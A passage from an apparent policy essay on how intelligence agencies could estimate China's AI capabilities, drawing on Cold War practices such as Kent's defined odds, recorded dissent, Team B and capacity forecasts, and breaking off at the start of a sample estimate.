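If every test gives only a lower bound, an analyst can always claim that a rival's model has more dangerous capabilities than the tests have found, and no result will refute the claim. The Air Force could make much the same argument about Soviet missiles that nobody had photographed. An agency can guard against such worst-case estimates by checking how much first results have usually risen with further testing, instead of assuming that they won't rise or that they could rise by any amount.

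### Weapons nobody had fully tested

Sceptics can reply that weapons also had hidden performance, which their owners sometimes misjudged. When the United States entered the Second World War, its submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had hardly tested with live warheads. It ran about ten feet too deep, and its detonators often failed. A Japanese spy with full access to the Navy's files would have reported that the torpedo worked, because the Navy believed it did. During the Cold War, neither superpower fired its intercontinental missiles along the routes they would have taken in a war, so each had to infer some of its own missiles' accuracy.

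The objection shows that the difference is one of degree. But a torpedo has one purpose, and its designers knew which questions to ask. In 1942 an American admiral had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net, measured the height of the holes and confirmed that the torpedoes were running too deep. A missile's main unknowns were its range, accuracy and reliability, and the energy in its fuel limited how far it could go. Armies did find new uses for old weapons, as the Germans did when they turned anti-aircraft guns on tanks, but the number of possible uses for a gun was limited.

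A general-purpose AI model has no such short list of uses. Its developer trains it on a vast range of material and may never have considered some of the tasks at which it excels. The model can therefore do worse or better than its developer expected, whereas an untested weapon was more likely to disappoint its designers than to do something they had never thought of.

Abilities tend to rise together, which limits how much can stay hidden. A model that is excellent at mathematics and programming will probably be good at breaking ciphers. Mythos Preview was already known for finding software flaws when Anthropic launched it in April, so an alert analyst could have predicted that it would weaken some cryptographic scheme. It would have been much harder to predict that the scheme would be HAWK, or how badly the model would weaken it. Analysts may do reasonably well if they forecast broad kinds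 of ability rather than specific feats.

### Measuring what first tests miss

An open-weight model is useful for measuring hidden capability because its weights do not change. An agency could retest DeepSeek V4 Pro every six months with the best harness and methods then available. Without further training, any properly measured gain would come from ability the model already had at release. The results would suggest that the hidden capability is small if the score levelled off after the first retest, and large if it was still climbing after two years.

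The agency would have to retest older American models the same way before concluding anything about the capability lag. If better methods improved GPT-5's results as much as V4 Pro's, the lag would stay about the same, even though both models were stronger than earlier tests had shown. The lag would change only if testers had been getting more out of one side's models than the other's.

Retesting can only improve the answers to questions that somebody has already asked. To estimate how many useful abilities nobody has thought of, an agency could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. It would give two teams the same model and have them search separately for dangerous tasks that it can perform. If one team finds A tasks, the other finds B, and C tasks appear on both lists, the estimated total is

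A × B ÷ C

Suppose one team finds 30 tasks and the other finds 40. If 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain hidden. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 300, which would mean the teams have missed more than 230.

The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every task is equally easy to find. Two teams of American hackers would tend to think of the same things, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The agency could reduce this error by choosing teams with different backgrounds, perhaps one of hackers and one of mathematicians, and by repeating the exercise with several models. If the estimates for similar models differed widely, the agency would learn that it still did not know even the size of the hidden part.

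## No deployed force to count: what could take its place

Testing can show what one copy of a rival's model does, but the rival's strength also depends on how many copies it can run. Missiles were simpler because the number of launchers limited how many could be fired at once. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, so it could fire at most 91 missiles in a first salvo, whatever their quality. A government with enough chips, however, can go from running one copy of a model to a million within hours.

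### How many copies a state can run

Computing power sets the limit:

copies = available inference compute ÷ compute per copy

A copy here means one stream of work, such as an agent looking for flaws in one program. Data centers normally run many streams from each loaded set of weights, so counting weight files would not give the number of copies.

Suppose two states have the same model, which uses 50 billion weights to produce each token. Each token takes about two calculations per weight, or 10¹¹ calculations. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs 5 × 10¹² calculations a second. The two states differ in how many chips they have, how good the chips are and what else they use them for. All these figures are invented.

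| | State A | State B | State B in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share free for this work | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Useful calculations per chip per second | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Available inference compute (calculations per second) | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Copies | 4,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,800,000 |

State A can run 20 times as many copies of the model as State B, but any test of the model would give both states the same score. In an emergency, State B can run nine times as many copies as before without building anything, by taking chips away from training runs and paying customers. Satellite photographs would probably show no change, because the chips were already in use and giving off heat. The number of copies a rival would run depends partly on how it chooses to use its chips, and it may not have decided yet.

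Even with an exact count of copies, an analyst would not know their effect. Suppose both states are looking for a way into an enemy network, and each copy independently has one chance in 100,000 of finding one. State B's 200,000 copies will succeed about 86 percent of the time and State A's four million almost always, so 20 times the capacity gains State A very little. But if the job is to translate intercepted phone calls, State A can translate 20 times as many as State B. The analyst would have to work out the value of extra copies separately for each task.

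### Three percent or seven months

Without an agreed unit, people have measured the American lead in whatever units their data came in.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | March 2026 | Users' votes on two models' answers | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Benchmark scores | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Scores on the LiveBench test | about 3% |
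| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Time taken to reach the same capability score | 7 months |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). It puts the gap at 2.7 percent, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the lower rating (The Next Web, 2026).

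That percentage means very little. Arena ratings work like those of chess players, where only the difference between two ratings predicts anything:

chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A 39-point lead gives the American model about a 56 percent chance of winning a vote. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap between the ratings would shrink to 1.6 percent. It is fairer to say that voters slightly preferred the American model. Many people ask Arena everyday questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on hard problems in research or hacking.

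The 3 percent figure that China Daily reported in October comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. A Chinese account of his report, 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), gives the scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, and the best Anthropic model got 83.4. The difference is 2.8 percent of the higher score. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of the 100 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so it would be just as accurate to say that DeepSeek's lost 14 percent more.

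Lea put the gap at about 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports his June figure of 6 percent. Chinese models clearly improved on these tests, but scores also bunch together near a test's maximum, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Lea warned that such rankings change. In November, the best Chinese model scored 28 percent below the best American one on Artificial Analysis's revised index. Anthropic had released that American model after Lea's report.

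Epoch AI measures the gap in months instead of points, and a small gap in points can be many months when scores are rising slowly. If the best American score on LiveBench had been rising by a third of a point a month (an invented rate), a gap of 2.3 points would be about seven months.

All four figures can therefore be right. They mislead only when somebody treats one of them as the size of America's lead in AI. The Cipher Brief reported that in May 2026, a month after Stanford's report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to hold useful talks on AI "because we are in the lead". James Lewis warned that each side could pick a statistic to suit it. None of these figures covers how many copies each country could run.

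Cold War officials had a milder form of this problem. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States, while the United States had more warheads, so a speaker could put either country ahead by choosing which to count. But both sides of the argument were counting physical objects.

### The China AI Power Report Act

A bill in Congress would have the government count China's AI resources more systematically. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report within 180 days of its becoming law, and then every year for three years. It lists 16 topics, and the main countable items are these:

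| What the report would count | What that would help estimate | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China last year and expected next year | The most computing China could do with its own chips | How well developers use them |
| American chips diverted to China, and computing rented abroad | Hidden additions to that total | Whatever investigators missed |
| Chip factories' monthly capacity, and the share of chips that work | Future supply | Whether the factories will meet the forecast |
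| Size and training compute of leading models | The scale of the developers' effort | The quality of their methods |
| Benchmark results, and skill at hacking, biology and AI research | What one copy can do | How many copies can run |
| Tokens processed worldwide with each model | How much work the model does | Who benefits, and how much |
| Use by the armed forces, government and industry | Adoption | The unit to measure it in |

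This is a better basis for an estimate than any single percentage, because it covers both what a model can do and how much computing is available to run it. The bill also requires officials to compare Chinese figures with American and allied ones where they can. But nine of the 16 topics concern chips, computing capacity or export controls, and the bill lists only three things the public part of the report must contain: last year's chip production, the forecast for next year, and how far Chinese AI technology has spread abroad.

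The emphasis on chips fits the purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), which says Congress needs the information to keep export controls up to date. But people tend to find other uses for a public number, and a forecast of chip production would depend on assumptions about factories, much as the Air Force's bomber forecast did.

Nobody could supply some of the other numbers the report would need, such as the total tokens processed worldwide with each important Chinese model. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody can count the tokens. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. If American officials can't measure this use at home, they probably can't measure it in China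 either.

Public marketplaces give a partial count. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October. If each copy handled 50 tokens a second, that would take about 650,000 copies working around the clock. The real number is much lower, because OpenRouter's total includes the text that users feed in. Many of those users are also outside China, so the count measures the model's popularity better than China's strength.

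The bill had made little progress by the summer of 2026. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in January by 47 votes to 0. In June its sponsor, James Moylan of Guam, submitted the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but it seems not to have reached the floor, since the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, has none under his name. The House did adopt a shorter amendment that tells the Pentagon's chief AI officer to give priority to tracking Chinese AI. The House then passed the defence bill, but a Senate vote to open debate failed in July, according to MeriTalk.

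Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the Senate version of the AI report bill on 7 August. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5382 (119th)* (2026) lists it there. The Pentagon's yearly report on China's military has firmer support, since the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to extend the requirement for it to 2032.

### Chips as a ceiling

A good chip count gives an upper limit on how many copies of a model a state can run, but it does not measure the skill of the people using the chips. Even that limit is uncertain. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary rather than an official count, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at $10 billion, or about 330,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Approved sales can overstate the number of chips a country has. By June, Washington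 had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reports that none had arrived, because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models. Counting data centers is even less reliable. The United States has 5,427 AI data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but one data center can hold a few hundred chips and another 100,000.

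### Years to absorb a model

Some writers think chips and test scores matter little until an army has learned to use its AI. The June article in The Cipher Brief calls America's lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the magazine that most programs get stuck between prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, clear legal authority and connections to older systems not designed for AI. Most military AI also depends on a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

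Politics can delay adoption too. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. It then refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. An analyst would have been wrong to assume that American forces could use the best American model.

A country with better models can still fall behind in the field if its military adopts them more slowly. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, but Chinese forces take 24 months to put a new model into service and American forces take 36. Chinese forces would be using models equal to American ones from 31 months ago, while American forces would be using models from 36 months ago. China would be five months ahead in the field even though its newest models trailed on every benchmark. These adoption delays are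 invented, and the article gives no measured figure for either country. It also says that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", but its one example of the Chinese military using DeepSeek comes from healthcare.

The claim that adoption takes years is also too broad. Vaynman and Volpe expected armed forces to convert civilian AI to military use within hours. Both estimates can be right, because loading a model onto a military server is quick, while retraining staff and rewriting procedures is slow. A hacking unit needs a model, computers and targets, but no new weapons and little reorganisation. A few months' lead in finding software flaws could therefore matter a great deal, whereas the same lead in planning an army's supplies probably would not. War can also speed up adoption, as Ukraine's rapid use of AI in drones suggests.

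Civilian adoption is easier to measure but harder to interpret. The Stanford index ranks the United States 24th, with 28 percent of people using AI, compared with 61 percent in Singapore, but few people would conclude that Singapore is the greater AI power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes a stronger case for looking at industry. It argues that cheap open models help China spread AI through factories, logistics networks and robotics, which reinforces its lead in manufacturing. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) notes that China also installs more industrial robots than the United States.

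But an installed machine may not do useful work. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, robots have a success rate of 89.4 percent in simulations and 12 percent in real households. A count of AI systems in factories or army units would also need a check on how well they work there.

### Comparing plans for war

Military analysts struggle to compare forces by counting even when AI isn't involved. Bowers and Hiim (2026), of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, point out that budgets and ship numbers make it look as if China is racing and the United States is barely responding, although few observers doubt that the two are competing. They give several reasons why such counts mislead. Two armed forces may solve the same problem with different equipment, or have different goals. China is preparing mainly for a war over Taiwan, while the United States has commitments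 around the world. Secrecy and rapid change also make strength in space and cyber operations almost impossible to measure.

One proposal is to compare operational concepts, which describe how a military intends to fight a future war. The comparison sorts each concept's aims into seven functions from American doctrine: command and control, intelligence, fires (attacks with missiles and other weapons), movement and maneuver, protection, sustainment, and information. By this comparison, the United States and China are both investing heavily in intelligence, command and fires, each with the other in mind. A Chinese concept from 2021, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, involves quickly finding weak points in the American military system and striking them with several kinds of forces.

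Bowers and Hiim's approach could give analysts a unit of measurement, although they are not writing about AI models. An analyst could break the Chinese concept into jobs, such as combining sensor data, choosing targets and assigning missiles. For each job, the analyst would ask whether Chinese models can do it, whether there are enough chips to do it at the necessary scale, and whether Chinese military units practise it. The result might be the number of targets a command post can handle in an hour with and without AI, which is much closer to a measure of military strength than a benchmark score is.

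This method would also discourage mirror-imaging, because it starts from the rival's plans. American analysts might have forecast the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles better if they had looked harder at how it meant to fight in Europe. But a published concept may be an aspiration, or even a deception. Bowers and Hiim concede that concepts will probably not show how a war would be fought or who would win it, and that concepts leave out industrial capacity and the ability to innovate. They want analysts to use concepts alongside the older counts.

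### Testing the measures against results

An agency could run an experiment to find out how much weight each measure deserves. It could have eight teams attack the same simulated network, four using the best current model and four using a model seven months older. Two of the teams with each model would get ten times as much computing power as the other two. In each of the resulting pairs, one team would have practised with its model for three months, so the eight teams would cover every combination. The agency could repeat the exercise with new teams until the differences were clear.

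If teams with the older model and more computing did as well as those with the newer model and less, chip counts would deserve more weight than a seven-month lag. If practised teams usually won regardless of their model or computing, adoption would matter most. The agency should then repeat the experiment with a different task, such as supplying an army whose communications keep failing, because the result for hacking may not hold there.

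Results outside the laboratory would be a harder test. Each year, analysts could rank a dozen countries by chips, benchmark scores, tokens processed and military use, and record what each ranking implied about the next year's cyber operations, military exercises and drone warfare. They would often struggle to identify who had carried out a cyberattack, and with so few countries they might need five years or more to tell whether a measure was good or had predicted well by chance. If none of the rankings predicted events better than the countries' defence budgets did, Congress would know that it needed different measures.

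## Which Cold War estimating practices still work for AI

Seven practices from the Cold War might help an agency estimate a rival's AI. Analysts adopted some after a failure, while others, such as forecasting from factory capacity, caused failures. The practices that govern how analysts reason and write mostly still work for AI, but not those that relied on missiles being large, slow to build and easy to count.

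### What a rival could build and what it has built

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he imagines an officer describing a photograph of a foreign airfield. The officer first states a fact, that the main runway is 10,000 feet long. He then judges from the aircraft parked there that the airfield is almost certainly military. Finally, he says that the country will probably lengthen the runway for its strategic bombers. Perhaps nobody knows whether it will, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

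Early estimates of the Soviet threat often blurred the distinction between what Soviet forces could do and what they were likely to do. From 1946 to 1952, according to Garthoff, the agencies regularly described an attack that Soviet forces could make in one and a half to two years, without saying how likely it was. They kept moving the estimated date later. Officials later learned from the missile gap how badly they could go wrong by treating a Soviet capacity for 500 missiles as a forecast.

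The distinction still matters for AI, but two categories are no longer enough, because a developer may keep a finished model private and the number of copies running can change within hours. An estimate should therefore separate what tests have shown a released model can do, what its developer probably has in private, what the developer could train with its current chips, and how many copies of a model it could run. A statement that China could run a million copies of a model may be correct, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that a million are running.

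### The underestimates of the 1960s

Analysts can also learn this lesson too well. After the missile gap, the agencies gave less weight to how many missiles Soviet factories could make and more to how many Soviet leaders would want. They decided that the leaders wanted enough to deter an American attack, and that a few hundred would do. Garthoff's figures show that the low forecast of 1964 was one of a series:

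| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The last two forecasts would probably have been further off if an arms control agreement had not frozen the number of launchers in 1972. Garthoff finds the mistake difficult to understand. A little mirror-imaging would have helped here, because the United States also wanted its missiles mainly for deterrence and had chosen to build more than 1,000 of them. By 1970 the agencies had become so cautious that they gave a range of 1,350 to 2,100, which was too wide to be much use.

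In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter used errors like these to attack the belief that the United States always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared about a decade of the Pentagon's yearly forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts were too low, and often even the high end of their range was too low. He added that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling, which is hard to reconcile with an arms race driven by inflated fears. Gray (*Understanding the Arms Race*, 1982) cites Wohlstetter's complaint that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but still thinks the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable, since each country treated the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programs closely.

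Wohlstetter's critics can reply that he chose a favourable decade. Forecasts from before and after that decade were mostly too high, and so were some forecasts made during it about other weapons. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 anti-missile launchers. It ended up with one site, which a treaty limited to 100 launchers. The treaty explains some of that difference, but the agencies also expected the Soviet Union to have missiles with several independently aimed warheads years earlier than it did.

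Wohlstetter was still right that analysts do not always exaggerate. The closest equivalent to the 1960s mistake would be to conclude that Chinese companies will be content to stay behind in AI because Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, and models a few months behind the best are good enough for that.

### Odds in defined terms

In March 1951 the agencies wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

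Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meaning of such words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The agencies never adopted it as a standard, although a survey by Kent's CIA colleague Wark suggested that they needed one. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that people generally agreed on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but disagreed about many other terms. When an opponent complained that odds would make the CIA sound like a betting shop, Kent replied, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." "Poets" was his name for opponents who thought that numbers gave a false air of precision to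 guesses about human affairs.

Later research supports Kent's case for stating odds as numbers. Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning* describes a forecasting tournament, sponsored by the intelligence agencies' research arm, in which the best forecasters also made the finest distinctions between probabilities. But stating clear odds did not prevent Kent's office from judging, in September 1962, that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba. A U-2 photographed them there the next month.

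Numerical odds let an agency keep score. A common method, the Brier score, is

score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

where N is the number of forecasts, each p is the probability an analyst gave to an event, and each o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An analyst who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. One who says 80 percent ten times and is right eight times scores 0.16.

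Scoring forecasts against outcomes should work better for AI than it did for Soviet weapons. An analyst who forecast the size of the Soviet bomber force waited years to learn the answer, but one who follows Chinese models could check dozens of forecasts in a year. The difficulty is that a test can miss what a model is able to do, because the result depends on how well the testers set it up. Analysts can therefore score a forecast that a Chinese model will complete a named simulated attack in three of ten attempts by 1 June, with a fixed budget for each attempt, but not a forecast that it will probably be able to break into a bank.

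Kent also had a rule that when nobody can give odds on something, analysts should call it "possible", with no adjective, and say no more. The rule suits untested skills that a model may have, provided analysts use "possible" rarely enough for readers to notice it.

### Recorded dissent

During the missile gap, the Army's and Navy's dissenting footnotes were closer to the truth than the main text of the estimates. Dissents also protected estimates from political pressure. In 1969 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected, through an aide, to a paragraph in a draft estimate. The paragraph said that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to become strong enough to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, removed it, but the State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissent, so readers of the estimate could still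 see the argument.

Dissent is less useful when it becomes a habit. The Air Force first objected in 1960 that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority, and Garthoff says it repeated the objection in most estimates on the subject for the next 30 years. Satellite photographs could not disprove a claim about what Soviet leaders wanted. An agency could avoid such stalemates by requiring dissenters to name evidence that would change their minds and a date by which they expect to see it.

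With that addition, recorded dissent works for AI. Many of the people best able to object are company engineers, who do not help write the estimates. But anyone can test an open-weight model and publish a different answer. Several groups did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their estimates of its lag ranged from two to eight months.

Dissent matters more now that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is also the White House's "AI czar", an appointment President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. NPR reports that Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research (*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). DiMolfetta describes the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*,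 2026). Two weeks later, Gold reported that the group was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly (*The national intelligence chief steering AI*, 2026).

Clayton therefore oversees the agencies that estimate Chinese AI while he leads policy that depends on their estimates. In September he rejected calls to pause AI development, pointing out that other countries were continuing. That argument is partly an intelligence judgment, and an analyst who thought Chinese developers were far behind would be contradicting him. No public evidence shows that Clayton has altered an estimate, but the risk has a Cold War precedent. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, disagreed with his own analysts about the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and their work often did not reach senior officials. Garthoff thinks the analysts were far closer to the truth than Gates.

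Clayton's two jobs could also help, because someone who deals with American AI companies and reads intelligence on Chinese ones is well placed to compare them. If the agencies record their dissents and outside groups keep publishing test results, Congress can at least check whether the estimates have begun to shift to fit the policy.

### Rival teams with the same evidence

The underestimates of the 1960s led to the best-known experiment in American intelligence. By the mid-1970s, several members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. They proposed giving outsiders the same secret evidence and asking them for an alternative estimate. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

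Three outside panels took part. One examined missile accuracy, another examined air defence, and the third, on Soviet objectives, became famous as Team B. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists the attendees on 18 August, including the historian Richard Pipes, who led the team, and Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defense. The organisers wanted people with a darker view of Soviet aims. A CIA memo, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, says the study was meant to find out whether the evidence could reasonably support a more threatening interpretation.

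In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B concluded that Soviet leaders might well expect within ten years to have enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. It saw no sign that the Soviet economy was limiting the build-up of strategic forces. The intelligence agencies had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and Team B considered this lack of evidence ominous.

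Garthoff judges that nearly all of its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong:

| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| Possible growth of the SS-16 mobile missile force | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| A military build-up at a growing pace | Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending |

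Team B's defenders value the exercise more than its forecasts. Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on Garthoff's paper, accepted that Team B got some things wrong, but argued that it made analysts face the possibility that Soviet leaders thought differently about nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) says some of the faults Team B identified still harm American assessments, including the habit of looking at each weapons program in isolation.

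The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that researchers found support in the interviews for the idea that Moscow sought superiority. They also found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons. Team B was therefore partly right about Moscow's aims, but it badly misjudged the risks Moscow would take.

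The design almost guaranteed an alarming answer, because the only outside team on Soviet objectives was made up of people chosen for their alarmed views. A fairer experiment would have included a team that leaned the other way. The political scientist Richard Betts regretted that the exercise ended before the two sides had fully debated their differences. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reviewed how both teams had worked, but did not try to decide which was right about the Soviet Union.

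Rival teams are worth using for AI if they start from different assumptions and make checkable forecasts. One team could assume that Chinese companies have much stronger models than they release, and another that they release their best. Each would forecast the dates and scores of the next three major Chinese releases. Both teams could also test the same downloaded model and settle some disagreements by experiment, which Team B and the CIA could not do.

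### Both sides and their reactions

Net assessment compares both sides and how each reacts to the other. The Pentagon has had an office for it since the early 1970s, which Andrew Marshall ran for more than 40 years. An example from Garthoff shows why the comparison matters. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, slightly fewer than the 1,060 the United States had added in the previous five years, yet Team B and others called the Soviet build-up "unprecedented". By 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000.

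The agencies kept most such comparisons out of National Intelligence Estimates. When CIA director Stansfield Turner began including rough calculations of what Soviet forces could accomplish against American ones, the military intelligence chiefs objected that only the Pentagon should judge American forces. The calculations also made Soviet forces look less formidable. In 1980 the dispute produced an estimate with two complete sets of main judgments, one from Turner and one from the military. The agencies eventually agreed that the CIA would work with the Pentagon's office and leave net assessment out of its estimates.

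Garthoff's broader criticism is that American analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans partly depended on what the United States did. In 1980 the American military chiefs believed Soviet leaders were confident the balance had shifted in their favour. The next year, Soviet intelligence went on an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies.

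Even a careful comparison can mislead if analysts misunderstand the rival's reasons. American estimators were puzzled that Moscow spent so much on air defences that American bombers could probably penetrate. Some strategists thought this spending was an irrational habit, and that Washington could exploit it by building more bombers to make Moscow waste even more money. Garthoff's simpler explanation is that Soviet planners also had to defend against other aircraft based in Europe, the Mediterranean and Asia.

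Net assessment matters even more for AI because American decisions affect Chinese progress quickly. A new American model gives Chinese developers something to distil, while limits on chip sales slow some of their work and encourage China to make its own chips. An estimate can also affect Chinese progress. If an alarming report led American companies to release their models sooner, Chinese companies would have stronger models to learn from. Agencies should therefore forecast what will probably happen under each likely American policy. To do this well, they would need much better information about American companies.

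### One decisive source

CORONA settled only the disputes about numbers of weapons. Officials went on arguing about missile accuracy and Soviet intentions into the 1980s, though CORONA had naturally raised hopes that some new means of collection would settle each dispute.

Agencies tracking AI should combine several partial sources rather than look for one decisive source, because satellites, tests and spies each leave large gaps that a combination can narrow. Suppose satellite images, chip records and informants would each miss a large secret training project 40 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But a company that rented chips abroad under another name might evade both satellites and chip records, so the real chance of missing the project would be higher. Agencies should therefore choose sources that fail for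 different reasons, even if none of them is the best available.

### Forecasts from production capacity

Long after the missile gap, the agencies kept projecting Soviet forces years ahead. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) notes that some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. By Garthoff's figures, it had 10,700 strategic warheads in total in 1990, including those on submarines and bombers.

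Part of the trouble with the forecasts was arithmetic. If a rival has five possible weapons programs, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of going ahead, an analyst can reasonably call each one likely. But the chance that all five will go ahead is 8 percent, and on average three will. By 1986 CIA analysts could account for this by running thousands of computer simulations in which each program's outcome varied, then seeing which total forces were likely. The method could have lowered the forecasts even though nobody knew which programs Moscow would cancel.

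The same correction would help with Chinese AI. If five companies each plan a training run that needs 100,000 advanced chips, and only 300,000 are available, at most three of the runs can happen at once, but an analyst who took each company's announcement at face value would expect all five.

Capacity is still a poor guide to how good the models will be. To forecast ability, analysts would do better to project recent test results six months or a year ahead, with a wide range. A chip count is more useful for estimating the maximum number of copies of a model. Analysts should keep that maximum in mind because, as in the 1960s, a rival may want more than they think it needs.

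### The practices against the five differences

| Practice | Fast copying | Private companies | Open papers and weights | Hidden capability | No force to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate "could build" from "has built" | Theft can close the gap overnight | Some finished models are private | Tests show what released models can do | Tests give only a minimum | "Could run" differs from "is running" | Works with more categories |
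| Give defined odds | New models soon test forecasts | Private models delay the check | Outsiders can check too | Forecasts must name the test and budget | Forecasts must name a unit | Works better than for missiles |
| Record dissent | Dissents go out of date sooner | Many experts are outside government | Outsiders can publish rival results | Testers can dispute each other's methods | Analysts can dispute the unit | Works if dissenters say what would change their minds |
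| Use rival teams | New releases settle some disputes | Teams can test opposite assumptions | Teams can test the same model | A second team may find more | Teams can try different measures | Works if the teams lean different ways |
| Compare both sides | Each side learns from the other | Agencies know too little about their own side | Both sides' models can take the same tests | Both sides' models need equal effort | Chips and adoption also need comparing | Works, and matters more |
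| Seek one decisive source | A stolen copy may leave no trace | There are dozens of developers | Tests miss private models | No test covers every task | Satellites cannot see copies | Fails |
| Project from capacity | Copying can replace some of the work | Companies change their plans | Papers reveal some training runs | Chips do not reveal skills | Chips limit the number of copies | Fails for ability, works as a ceiling on copies |

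### A model estimate

An estimate using the practices that still work could be short. The test results and the chip figure in this example come from published sources, but the odds and the dissent are invented.

> **The best Chinese AI models, 5 December 2026 to 1 June 2027**
>
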